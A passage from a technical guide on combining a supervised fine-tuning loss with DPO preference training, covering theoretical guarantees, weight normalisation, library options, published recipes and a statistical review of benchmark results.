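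For a convex class, this gap is probably minor. If the pairs are independent and rewards lie between 0 and R, a standard concentration bound limits the sampling error in the average baseline reward to about R · √(D/(2N)) for all rewards in the class at once. The error enters the proof twice and would add about 0.06 to the bound of 0.69 in the first row of the table. Reusing the labels does not weaken this limit, because it holds for whichever reward the labels favour.

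### Corrupted labels and length bias

Real datasets also contain careless or malicious labels, and labellers often favour long answers. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to both problems. Its method, DPO-COV, keeps the SFT term and changes the DPO loss in two ways. It subtracts a penalty of ω per token from the reward when optimising the policy. It also gives each pair its own noise term, which shifts the reward gap inside the sigmoid, and penalises each shift by λ times its size so that most stay at zero.

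The best noise terms have an exact formula. Substituting it shows that a pair's weight in the gradient cannot exceed βλ, compared with β in plain DPO, so a mislabelled pair has less effect on the update.

Let S be the total size of the true noise over all pairs, and let C now be the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy. For a convex reward class, Chen and colleagues prove that

shortfall ≤ (C² + 1) · (3 + e^R) · √(S + 5D) / √N

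The shortfall here counts the true reward minus the length and KL penalties, so it measures success at the trade-off the developer chose through ω. It doesn't show whether ω removes exactly the labellers' length bias. The factor 3 + e^R is about 6 for R = 1 and 151 for R = 5, a large improvement on 22,000. Like the earlier theorem, this one uses an exact average over the baseline, while the practical algorithm uses the sampled chosen responses.

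The bound tolerates only a little corruption. Reversing a reward gap of 1 requires a noise term of size 2, so 250 reversed labels among 60,000 make S equal to 500. With D = 100, this raises the bound by 41%. If 10% of the labels are reversed, the bound is five times as large as with clean labels. S then grows in proportion to N, so collecting more data no longer brings the bound towards zero.

The theorem also does not show that the noise correction helps. It requires λ to be at least σ(R), and at those values the cap affects only pairs with a reward gap below −R, which no reward in the class can produce. The estimated noise is therefore always zero under the theorem's assumptions. Chen and colleagues have proved that the combined loss with a length penalty withstands a small amount of corruption without the correction.

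Their experiment set λ to 0.7, so the correction acts on margins below about −0.85. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 7,000 pairs and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Preview. DPO-COV reached 7.6%, plain DPO 6.3% and DPO with only the SFT term 5.5%, compared with 4.9% for the reference model. Differences this small, from one model and one small dataset, are weak evidence for any ranking of the methods.

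## Setting up a run

The theorem's formulas for β and η don't give usable values for a real model, so developers choose both by experiment. Adding the SFT term takes little work, but deciding which responses to imitate and how heavily to weight the term is harder. A weight copied from elsewhere can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more.

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and freeze a copy of it.
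2. Collect preference pairs, and set aside prompts for tuning and for a final test.
3. Decide which responses the SFT term should imitate.
4. Choose β, the weight of the SFT term, and whether to sum or average its log-probabilities over tokens.
5. Train with several SFT weights, including zero, and save checkpoints often.
6. Keep the checkpoint whose fresh samples do best with an independent judge.

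One pass over the data looks like this when the SFT term imitates the chosen responses:

```
for each batch of (prompt, chosen, rejected):
    lp_w,  lp_l  = summed log-probabilities under the policy
    ref_w, ref_l = the same under the frozen reference policy
    margin     = beta * ((lp_w - ref_w) - (lp_l - ref_l))
    preference = -log(sigmoid(margin))
    sft        = -lp_w        # or -lp_w / length of chosen
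    loss       = mean(preference + weight * sft)
    update the policy to reduce loss
```

Setting the SFT weight to zero in this code gives plain DPO. The SFT term reuses `lp_w`, so it needs no extra pass through the model, as Liu and colleagues point out. The sums cover only the response tokens.

The loss on the first batch should be 0.69 plus the weighted SFT loss, because every margin starts at zero. Any other value points to a mistake, such as using the wrong reference policy or leaving on dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

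### The reference policy and the pairs

The documentation of Swift, a training library, recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. This step matters most when other models wrote the pairs, because the starting model may assign their answers very low probability. Regularising towards a poor reference policy can also lead to poor results later, as Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *IRPO*.

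Developers who train a small adapter instead of the whole model need to check which model their software uses as the reference policy. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fine-tuned an adapter for Qwen3.5-4B on 862 examples, then continued training the same adapter with a combined loss. The reference policy was the model with a frozen copy of the fine-tuned adapter. Switching the adapter off instead would have made the original model the reference, and the margins would not have started at zero.

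By default, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, part of the widely used TRL library, cuts each prompt and response to 1,024 tokens in total and keeps the beginning, so long responses can lose their endings. If a chosen response is cut, the SFT term doesn't train the model on how to finish it. The cut may also remove the difference that decided the labeller's choice. Raising the limit or dropping the affected pairs avoids both problems.

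Pairs can also be too easy. In 447 of Yuan's 647 pairs, the chosen response had about 190–226 words and the rejected one about 86–100. Yuan averaged log-probabilities over tokens in the preference loss because the policy could otherwise have separated the responses in these pairs by length alone. Comparing average lengths before training will reveal this kind of imbalance.

### Which responses to imitate

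The chosen responses are the sensible default for the SFT term. They need no extra data collection, and the preference data cover them, as the guarantee requires. But the SFT term requires the chosen responses to be good, whereas DPO only requires them to be better than the rejected ones.

Suppose a pair about the student's email contains the curt answer and the advice to ignore the professor. Labellers rightly choose the curt answer, and DPO learns a correct comparison. But the SFT term trains the model to be curt, even if the reference policy already writes polite replies.

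NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes adding an SFT loss on the chosen responses because the preference pairs did not come from the reference policy. NVIDIA also used a reward model to select pairs with high-quality chosen responses. A variant that wastes less data keeps every pair in the DPO loss and applies the SFT term only to chosen responses above a quality threshold.

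A second option, which Liu and colleagues also mention, is to use the reference model's own samples. This suits a dataset whose chosen responses are worse than what the model already writes. Training on the samples pulls the policy towards the reference policy, as in Fisch and colleagues' version. On average this pull is zero at the start, when the two policies are identical, and appears only once the policy drifts. The term therefore protects existing quality, but the model learns nothing new from it. The coverage requirement is also plausibly met if the samples resemble the responses in the pairs.

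A developer can improve on this by drawing several samples per prompt and training the policy to imitate only the one that a judge ranks highest. The policy then also learns the judge's biases, so a different judge should evaluate the checkpoints.

Outside demonstrations, such as replies written by university staff, are useful when neither the pairs nor the reference model provides good answers. Of the three options, only this one can bring in a new kind of answer. But the preference data may not cover these demonstrations, and then the guarantee does not apply. They may also differ from the pairs in style, so the SFT term pulls the policy towards text that the labellers never compared with anything.

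Both alternatives require more computation than imitating the chosen responses, because the policy has to process a third response for each pair. This increases the policy's computation by roughly half if the responses are of similar length. The reference policy doesn't process the third response, because the SFT term doesn't use reference probabilities.

A small blind comparison can show which responses the supervised loss should imitate. If a judge prefers the chosen responses to the reference model's samples on the same prompts, the chosen responses are the better target. If the judge prefers the model's samples, the loss can use those or a filtered set of the chosen responses. Hugging Face gives similar advice for another method, APO. It recommends the variant that raises the likelihood of the chosen responses when the model is worse than them, and the variant that lowers it when the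 model is already better.

The supervised loss differs from the pretraining term that Ouyang and colleagues added for InstructGPT. Their term used pretraining data rather than answers to the prompts in the preference data, so it doesn't correspond to the baseline policy in the derivation and does little directly to keep good answers probable. A run can use both terms.

### How large the SFT weight really is

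The strength of the SFT term depends on its weight and on whether the loss sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens. For a response of T tokens, a weight of w on the sum equals a weight of w · T on the average. For a 300-token answer, a weight of 0.005 on the sum equals 1.5 on the average, so a developer who copies 0.005 into code that averages makes the term 300 times weaker for that answer.

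The second possible mistake is leaving out β. In the derivation, the weight on the sum is ηβ. With η = 0.005 and β = 0.01, that is 0.00005, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.015 on the average.

The useful comparison is with DPO's own push on the chosen response. At the start of training, DPO raises its summed log-probability with weight β/2, so

initial ratio = SFT push / preference push = 2w/β

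The table shows three interpretations of "an SFT weight of 0.005" at β = 0.01. The last column assumes that the 300-token answer has a log-probability of −400, which is typical of the chosen responses in one of Liu and colleagues' runs.

| How the code uses 0.005 | Weight on the sum | Weight on the average | Initial ratio | Loss on the first batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the sum | 0.005 | 1.5 | 100% | 2.69 |
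| Multiplies the sum, then by β | 0.00005 | 0.015 | 1% | 0.71 |
| Multiplies the average | 0.000017 | 0.005 | 0.3% | 0.70 |

In the first row, the SFT loss affects training as strongly as the preference loss from the first step. In the second, its effect is barely noticeable until the margin is large. You can tell the first row from the others by the first-batch loss. You can tell whether the SFT loss is summed or averaged by printing it unweighted, since a sum is in the hundreds and an average is usually around 1 or 2.

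Liu and colleagues chose 0.005 for η, and their formula multiplies it by β, as in the second row, but whether that row describes their experiments is only partly settled. Some text copies of the paper list further values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5 under "eta", but the NeurIPS proceedings version prints β there, so the copies have probably lost the first letter of "beta". The experiments therefore used β = 0.01 with the UltraFeedback data, 0.05 with the smaller dataset and 0.5 in a later set of runs.

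The paper does not say whether the training code followed the formula or used the larger SFT weight of 0.005. The larger weight seems somewhat more likely, because the chosen responses ended up with notably higher log-probabilities than under DPO. Under the formula, the SFT loss would add only 1% to the initial push, which seems small for such a difference, although the SFT gradients of many responses could reinforce one another. Anyone reproducing the runs should check the line of the published code that adds the two losses.

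### Summing or averaging

In their later runs, Liu and colleagues gave the SFT term a weight of 0.2 and averaged it over the tokens of each chosen response, so that short and long responses would contribute about equally. If the term were summed instead, a 1,000-token answer would contribute about fifty times as much to the SFT loss as a 20-token one.

Averaging only the SFT term makes the anchor weakest for long answers, because DPO still uses sums. The initial ratio becomes 2α/(βT), where α is the weight on the average and T is the answer's length in tokens. At α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the ratio is 20% for a 20-token answer but 0.4% for a 1,000-token one. Summing the SFT term as well keeps the ratio the same for every pair and matches the derivation.

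Some code instead averages over all the chosen tokens in a batch. Every token then has the same weight, roughly α divided by the average length. But if each processor handles only one pair at a time and averages separately, the loss is again averaged per response. Changing the batch size per processor can therefore change the loss slightly, even if the total batch size stays the same.

Liu and colleagues' experiments don't show which normalisation is better, because their summed and averaged runs also differed in β and training code. For responses of similar length, the choice hardly matters once the developer has converted the weight.

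Yuan averaged both parts of the loss over tokens, with β = 0.5 and an SFT weight of 0.5. The answer length T therefore cancels, and the initial ratio of the SFT push to the DPO push is 2 · 0.5/0.5, or 200%. With an ordinary summed DPO loss, the same settings would give a ratio of 0.7% for a 300-token answer. A β of 0.5 on an average corresponds to about 0.0017 on a sum over 300 tokens.

### Choosing β and the weight

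Hugging Face and Swift both default to β = 0.1 for DPO, a reasonable starting point with summed log-probabilities. With 300-token answers, weights of 0.2, 1 and 5 on a token-averaged SFT loss then give initial SFT-to-DPO gradient ratios of about 1%, 7% and 33% on the chosen answer. Those three weights and zero make a good first sweep.

A sweep over β should scale the SFT weight by the same factor as β. Otherwise, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 also makes the SFT term ten times stronger relative to DPO, and you can't tell which change affected the results. Code that multiplies the SFT weight by β does this automatically.

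The initial ratio is useful only for comparing settings. It doesn't account for how the gradients of different responses combine, and it doesn't predict how much the chosen log-probability will rise. Different datasets may need different ratios, so the sweep result matters more than a published value.

Liu and colleagues selected η partly by the loss on held-out pairs. This is risky for the reasons given earlier for DPO. Comparing combined losses between runs also favours a small η, because the SFT loss is positive and the same policy therefore gets a lower combined loss when η is smaller. Judging samples from each run gives a fair comparison because the measure doesn't depend on η.

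### Published recipes

The first recipes for adding a likelihood term to a preference loss, all from 2024, differ a good deal in form:

- DPO-Positive, from Pal and colleagues' *Smaug*, puts a penalty inside the sigmoid. It is zero until the chosen response becomes less probable than it was under the reference policy. With their weight of 50, the upward push on that response then becomes 51 times as large for the same value inside the sigmoid.
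- *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO) drops the reference policy from the DPO loss and adds the SFT loss. It therefore needs only one model in memory.
- Hong, Lee and Thorne's *ORPO* starts from the SFT loss and adds a small preference term, based on the odds of the two responses. It also has no reference policy, and it replaces the separate supervised stage.
- Pang and colleagues' *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* adds an averaged SFT loss to DPO. The chosen responses are the model's own reasoning steps that led to a correct answer, so imitating them is fairly safe.

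Two large developers added an SFT loss to DPO the same year. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports a weight of 0.2 for this loss and cites Pang and colleagues, so Meta probably averaged the loss over tokens. NVIDIA tried much smaller SFT weights and much smaller values of β for Nemotron-4.

Yuan's study and Hugging Face's current documentation give more recent settings. The documentation lists the loss weights for Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), a method for models that process images as well as text. MPO combines DPO with an SFT loss and BCO, a loss that trains the implicit reward to classify single responses as good or bad.

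| Recipe | Role of the SFT term | SFT weight | β | Normalisation of the SFT term | Initial ratio at 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | Penalty inside the sigmoid | 50 | 0.3 | Sum | 0 until the chosen response falls |
| CPO | Added to DPO without a reference | 1 | 0.1 | Sum in the formula | Not comparable |
| ORPO | Main loss; preference term weighted 0.1 for Mistral | 1 | None | Average | Not comparable |
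| Pang and colleagues | Added to DPO | 1 | 0.1 | Average | 7% |
| Llama 3 | Added to DPO | 0.2 | 0.1 | Probably average | 1% |
| Nemotron-4 | Added to DPO | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | Not stated | Depends on the run |
| Liu and colleagues, main runs | Added to DPO | 0.005, perhaps times β | 0.01 and 0.05 | Sum | 1%, or 100% and 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, later runs | Added to DPO | 0.2 | 0.5 | Average | 0.3% |
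| MPO | Added to DPO (0.8) and BCO (0.2) | 1 | 0.1 assumed | Not stated | 7% if averaged |
| Yuan | Added to averaged DPO | 0.5 | 0.5 | Average | 200% |

CPO and ORPO have no initial ratio because their preference terms do not start from a margin of zero. In the other recipes, the SFT weights range only from 0.2 to 1, but the initial ratios range from 0.3% to 200%. It is therefore safe to copy a weight only if you also copy β and the normalisation of both losses, and your responses are of similar length.

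### Options in training libraries

In the current version of TRL, a developer gets the combined loss by listing two loss types, "sigmoid" for DPO and "sft", and giving each a weight. Each weight defaults to 1. The documentation doesn't state whether "sft" is summed or averaged over tokens. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the initial ratio is about 7% if the loss is averaged over 300 tokens but 2,000% if it is summed, which would make training little more than supervised fine-tuning. A developer can check which it is by printing the SFT loss on one batch.

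TRL's option for the memory-saving Liger kernel accepts only one loss type, so it can't combine DPO with a supervised loss. For anything the options don't cover, such as imitating the reference model's samples, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* recommends writing a subclass of the trainer that replaces only its loss function.

Older scripts often set `rpo_alpha` instead, which Hugging Face no longer lists among the trainer's options. An earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the loss as the SFT loss plus a weighted DPO loss, which suggests that the option multiplies the DPO loss. In Swift 3.8, the same option sets the proportion of SFT loss to mix in. At a value of 0.2, the SFT loss has five times the weight of the DPO loss under the first reading and one fifth of its weight under the second. Anyone moving an old script to a new library therefore needs to check which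 loss the old code multiplied.

Other libraries offer similar controls. Swift 4.1 has a list of loss weights, and a proposed change to Axolotl would add matching lists of loss types and weights. Twinkle provides CPO, with an example that sets the SFT loss weight to 1, and ORPO, with a preference weight of 0.1.

### Other methods called RPO

RPO can refer to different losses in different papers and programs. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) fits the difference between two implicit rewards to the difference between two scores from a reward model. It also uses η differently, for the scale of those scores. The Nemotron-4 report is especially confusing because NVIDIA first ran DPO with an SFT term and then ran this reward-aware method, which it calls RPO.

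EasyDeL, another training library, expands the name of its `rpo_alpha` option as "Relative Preference Optimization", a third method. The older TRL documentation uses "RPO paper" for a work on iterative preference tuning. Yuan uses "RPO" for the loss of Liu and colleagues, although averaging the DPO part makes it a different loss in practice. "IRPO" can likewise mean either the iterative method of Pang and colleagues or the Implicit Policy Regularized Preference Optimization of Jang and colleagues. Only the formula in the paper or the loss function in the code reliably shows which method is meant.

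### Training and choosing a checkpoint

Lambert notes that DPO caught on only after developers discovered that it needs surprisingly low learning rates. Liu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 128 for models of about 7 billion parameters. They trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback and two on the smaller dataset, which took three to five hours on eight GPUs. Their table lists a warm-up ratio of 1.0, which is probably a misprint for 0.1, because at 1.0 the learning rate would have risen throughout the run.

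Adapter training needs a higher learning rate than full training because it updates far fewer parameters. Hugging Face suggests about 10⁻⁵, compared with its default of 10⁻⁶ for full training, and Yuan used 5 × 10⁻⁵.

By default, TRL also trains for three epochs and saves a checkpoint every 500 steps. With 60,000 pairs and a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 470 steps, so the first checkpoint would come after the point where DPO often peaks. Saving every 5% of the first epoch means saving about every 23 steps.

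A control run with zero SFT weight is essential for interpreting the others. Yuan's study had no such control, so it couldn't attribute the damage it found on some tasks to either part of the loss. The control should use the same code, data, β and learning rate as the other runs. It should also be evaluated at its own best checkpoint, because comparing final checkpoints would favour whichever loss overoptimises later.

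Choosing among many weights and checkpoints will favour lucky scores, so the final comparison needs prompts that were not used in the selection. Liu and colleagues kept 200 prompts for this, but they trained with a single random seed and reported no error bars. Repeating the best combined run and the control with two or three more seeds shows whether the difference between them exceeds the variation between runs.

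The model should be tested the way people will use it. Yuan trained with weights compressed to four bits and measured a final margin of about 7, but the same adapter had a margin of only about 3 on the uncompressed model. A checkpoint chosen at one precision may not be the best at another.

Automatic scoring also needs a manual check. In one of Yuan's tasks, the model extracted details from company filings, and its measured accuracy partway through training was only 62%. Most of the apparent errors were harmless format changes, such as "1" instead of "Item 1". Once the scorer accepted these, accuracy was 99%. A developer who trusted the first score would have rejected a good checkpoint.

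## Comparing the combined loss with DPO

Adding a supervised loss to DPO has raised scores on open-ended chat by a few points at most, and the experiments are too small to distinguish such gains from noise. The gains are much larger on some tasks with a right answer, such as solving school mathematics problems and calling software tools.

### Two series of chat models

Liu and colleagues trained two series of models with about 7 billion parameters, copying the set-up of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. In the beta series, the reference policy was a Mistral model given supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the preference dataset was UltraFeedback. In the gemma series, the reference policy was a Gemma model fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, and the preference data were 7,000 pairs from a mixture of public datasets. Each series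 had one DPO run and one RPO run, which used the same β, learning rate and batch size.

The researchers then had the models answer 200 held-out prompts and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers in random order. They discarded the judgements they considered "undesired", without explaining what that meant, and kept 150. RPO beat DPO in 56.0% of these comparisons in the beta series and 54.0% in the gemma series.

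They also used two public benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers to 160 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval 2.0, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own answers. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Series | Model | Win rate against reference policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw |
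|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | Reference policy | – | 5.088 | 7.19% | 4.69% |
| Beta | Released DPO model | – | 7.200 | 13.20% | 10.99% |
| Beta | DPO | 77.3% | 7.278 | 21.15% | 17.27% |
| Beta | RPO | 79.0% | 7.381 | 23.28% | 21.01% |
| Gemma | Reference policy | – | 7.266 | 8.35% | 4.61% |
| Gemma | Released DPO model | – | 7.719 | 14.78% | 12.14% |
| Gemma | DPO | 67.3% | 7.688 | 15.36% | 13.69% |
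| Gemma | RPO | 71.7% | 7.916 | 15.51% | 13.85% |

The later runs with a token-averaged SFT term added a third pair of models, again from the gemma series. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RPO got 49.9% right, DPO 45.3% and the reference policy 45.4%. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, RPO led DPO by 79.1% to 75.7% on the easier part and trailed by 0.2 points on the harder part. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the two methods tied at 54.2%, and RPO led by 2.4 points on a stricter version.

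### How much of this could be noise

With 150 comparisons, a win rate of 56% has a 95% interval of about 48% to 64%, which includes 50%. A win rate of 54% has an interval of 46% to 62%. Pooling the two series gives a win rate of 55% over 300 comparisons, with an interval of 49% to 61%. Some of the reported percentages only make sense if a tie counts as half a win, and ties would narrow these intervals. But more than 40% of the beta comparisons would have to be ties for their interval to exclude 50%.

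The AlpacaEval results are no more decisive. If each of the 805 questions is an independent win or loss, the difference between two scores of about 22% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. With length control, RPO's gain is 2.1 points in the beta series, about one standard error, and a negligible 0.15 points in the gemma series. The beta gain is 3.7 points without length control, so longer answers probably account for part of it. When the judge compared the two gemma models' answers directly, RPO won 52.0%, or 51.3% with length control.

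The GSM8K result is the strongest because answers are scored without a judge and the gap of 4.6 points, on 1,319 test problems, is a little over two standard errors.

These calculations account only for the noise from a limited number of questions. Training again with another random seed would also change the scores, and Liu and colleagues used only one seed. The benchmarks together therefore compare only three pairs of trained models. RPO did better overall in each pair, but that would happen one time in eight if the methods were equally good.

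The choice of training settings may matter more than the SFT term. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Liu and colleagues' own DPO run in the beta series beat the released DPO model by 8 points, nearly four times the gain from the SFT term. A slightly better DPO run could have matched RPO. The tuning was also uneven, because the researchers tuned η, a setting only RPO has, but took the shared settings from a published DPO recipe that may have suited DPO better.

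Using GPT-4 as the judge is another weakness, because GPT-4 also scored the responses in UltraFeedback. Both methods were therefore trained on its ratings, and RPO was also trained directly on the responses it rated highest. Human readers may not share GPT-4's preference for RPO.

### Verified answers in mathematics and science

In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found much larger gains on reasoning tasks. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat, which wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. A program checked the final answers, and the researchers paired solutions that had correct answers with solutions that had wrong ones, producing 55,000–60,000 pairs. They built similar datasets from ARC and MATH, a set of competition problems.

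Their full method repeats this process, reaching 81.6% on GSM8K after four rounds. Only the first round isolates the effect of the SFT term, because all the methods train on the same pairs in that round.

| Training in the first round | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
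| SFT on chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO with SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

The SFT term added 11.3 points to DPO on GSM8K and 5.3 on MATH. Both gains are at least six standard errors, counting only noise from the choice of questions. The gains on ARC-Challenge, 2.0 points over plain DPO and 1.3 over DPO after SFT, could be chance. All these results appear to come from single runs, and the researchers don't describe a separate search for plain DPO's best settings. However, an 11-point gain is hard to explain by variation between runs or by poor settings for plain DPO.

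On all three tasks, the combined loss improved on the starting model by about the sum of the gains from SFT alone and DPO alone. On GSM8K, it gained 17.5 points, compared with a sum of 15.8. On MATH, it gained 5.2 points, compared with a sum of 4.2, and on ARC-Challenge both figures were 7.0.

Running SFT first and DPO afterwards did not have this effect. On GSM8K, DPO lowered the log-probability of the chosen solutions, especially when it started from the SFT model. Adding the SFT term to the DPO loss raised it. SFT alone made the rejected solutions more probable along with the chosen ones. The model apparently needs to keep imitating correct solutions while DPO makes incorrect ones less probable.

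There are three reasons why imitation may matter more here than in chat:

- A correct final answer is good in itself, whereas a chosen chat response may only be the better of two poor ones.
- Lost probability is more dangerous in mathematics. In chat, an equally good reply can often take up what the chosen one loses, but a correct derivation can go wrong at a single digit, so more of the probability it loses may go to wrong answers.
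- The model wrote nearly all the chosen solutions itself. They were already fairly probable, so imitating them did not pull the model towards an unfamiliar style.

The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The small gain on ARC fits the first. A model can guess the right option about one time in four, so some of the chosen solutions probably contained bad reasoning. Pang and colleagues caution that the SFT term may not be necessary when other models wrote the pairs. They also note that they did not test general instruction-following, where there is no clear best answer.

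### Twenty variants of DPO

The most common argument against changing the DPO loss comes from *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026). Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with plain DPO and 19 alternatives, using five seeds for each, and tested the resulting models on GSM8K. No alternative was significantly better than plain DPO after correction for multiple tests, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

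The combined loss was not among the 20 methods compared. Three related methods were included, all of which appeared in the previous section's recipes, and two of them ranked first and second.

| Method | How it supports the chosen response | GSM8K accuracy | Gain over DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | SFT is the main loss | 53.9% | 4.1 points | 0.013 |
| DPO-Positive | Penalty if its probability falls below the reference | 53.6% | 3.9 points | 0.019 |
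| CPO | SFT loss in the original method | 51.4% | 1.7 points | 0.22 |
| DPO | None | 49.8% | – | – |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but with 19 tests, about one would be significant by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and gives 0.0026. If the plan had been to test only the three related methods, the threshold would have been 0.017, and ORPO's result would have been significant. Nobody made that plan before seeing the results, so this is only a hint that supporting the chosen response helps.

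The study also had too few runs to rule out useful gains. Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, but plain DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds. If both methods vary that much, an 80% chance of detection requires a true difference of about 4.6 points at the usual significance threshold and nearly 8 at the corrected one. The lack of a significant winner is therefore weak evidence against a gain of 2 or 3 points.

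Even the size of the variation is in doubt. Li found that a software bug had fed the data in the same order regardless of the seed, and 12 of the 20 methods had identical final losses in all five runs. After fixing the bug, Li retrained DPO with three seeds and measured a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If that figure is right, ORPO's lead is far too large to be due to chance.

Even if ORPO really did beat DPO, that would not show that combining the two losses helps. In Li's retrained runs, SFT alone scored 54.4%, about the same as ORPO, although the SFT run used the dataset's own solutions instead of the model's. At this size, ORPO may have done well simply because it is mostly SFT.

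The ranking also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SFT scored 76.4%, barely above the untrained model's 75.8%, while DPO scored 83.9%. Li did not repeat the 20-way comparison at that size. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model already did better than Pang and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 after one round of training, so their 11-point gain may not carry over to current models either.

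Tuning can also reverse the ranking. Li used each method's published default settings, whereas *PORT* (2024) tuned four methods separately on GSM8K, with rejected solutions made by corrupting digits in correct ones. After tuning, DPO scored 58.9% and ORPO 55.4%.

### Recent experiments with and without the SFT term

*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the clearest recent test on chat data. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback with plain DPO and with DPO plus an SFT loss on the chosen responses, trying five weights for the SFT loss. The best weight raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 24.3% to 26.1%, close to the gain that Liu and colleagues found in their beta series. The raw win rate stayed at 21.9%. The share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability rose only from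 55.9% to 56.3%.

Even this small gain is probably overestimated, because the researchers chose the weight by its AlpacaEval score and then reported that same score. If five equally good models had scores that varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest score would exceed the average by about 1.7 points through luck.

*Exploring the Generalizability of Factual Hallucination Mitigation via Enhancing Precise Knowledge Utilization* (2025), a study of factual accuracy, found that neither adding an SFT loss to DPO nor running SFT first improved on plain DPO. Adding the loss did score higher on AlpacaEval than running SFT first (63.9% against 54.5%), which agrees with Pang and colleagues' finding that SFT before DPO is no substitute for an SFT term during it.

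*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) compared DPO with MPO, which includes an SFT loss, on models that process images. The effect depended on the task. The SFT loss made training more stable, but the researchers suspect it caused overfitting on simple examples.

The largest recent effect was in tool use. In *Agentic-DPO* (2026), small models learned from expert demonstrations to call software tools in a strict format. Without the SFT term during preference training, a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.5% and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 62.5%. These scores were 14–18 points lower than with the full recipe and varied more between seeds. Without an initial SFT stage, both models scored zero because the software could not parse anything they wrote. As in mathematics, the chosen answers were reliable and a small deviation could ruin the result.

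Even reliable chosen responses can be poor targets for SFT if the model can already do better. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that SFT on the chosen responses alone made the open Olmo model worse on every evaluation. The responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the developers suspect that they were weaker than the data Olmo had already seen. DPO on the same chosen responses, paired with worse ones from a smaller model, produced strong gains. The experiment did not include a combined loss, but adding an SFT term on those responses would have pushed the model in the same direction as the SFT that made it worse.

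These results suggest trying the SFT term first where the chosen answers are reliable and better than the model's usual output. On ordinary chat data, a developer can expect a gain of perhaps 0 to 2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test needs to compare at least four training methods: DPO, the combined loss, SFT on the chosen responses, and SFT followed by DPO. Without the two SFT baselines, a gain for the combined loss could mean only that the model needed more supervised training, which may also explain ORPO's result.

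Each method should get the same number of tuning runs. Twelve runs per method could cover every combination of four values of β and three learning rates for DPO, and every combination of two values of β, two learning rates and three SFT weights for the combined loss.

The SFT term may change both how far the policy moves from the reference policy and the direction it moves in. Cho and colleagues argue that a weight large enough to correct DPO's faults makes the term dominate the update and tends to move the model away from the reference policy. In other settings the term might hold the policy back, and stopping DPO earlier could then give the same result with less effort. To distinguish a change in distance from a change in direction, we can plot win rate against KL divergence from the reference policy for both methods' checkpoints. If the curves coincide, the term has only changed how far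 the policy moves. If the combined loss has a higher win rate at the same KL, the term has improved the direction. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues made such a plot.

If GPT-4 labelled the training pairs, a model from another developer should judge the outputs, and people should check a sample of its decisions. Tasks that a program can score don't need a judge model.

Raw win rates can be badly misleading if they don't control for answer length. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports that, on a Mistral 7B chat model, CPO beat DPO by 8.5 points in raw AlpacaEval win rate but trailed by 0.2 points with length control. Test reports should give both win rates and the average answer length.

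The table shows how many direct comparisons between two models are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, assuming no ties.

| True win rate against DPO | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 56% | 540 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

Detecting a 3-point gain, from 50% to 53%, therefore takes about 2,200 comparisons, nearly 15 times as many as Liu and colleagues had for each series. With 150 comparisons, they could detect a difference only if the true win rate was about 61% or higher. AlpacaEval's 805 questions are enough to detect a true win rate of about 55% or higher.

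Those 2,200 comparisons would show only that one trained model is better than another. To compare the methods, a developer has to train each of them several times with different random seeds. If retraining makes the win rate vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, eight pairs of runs, each with its own 600 prompts, give about an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gain. That takes 16 training runs and 4,800 comparisons. The analysis is a t-test on the eight win rates. The figure of 1.5 is a guess, which a developer should replace with an estimate from a few pilot runs.

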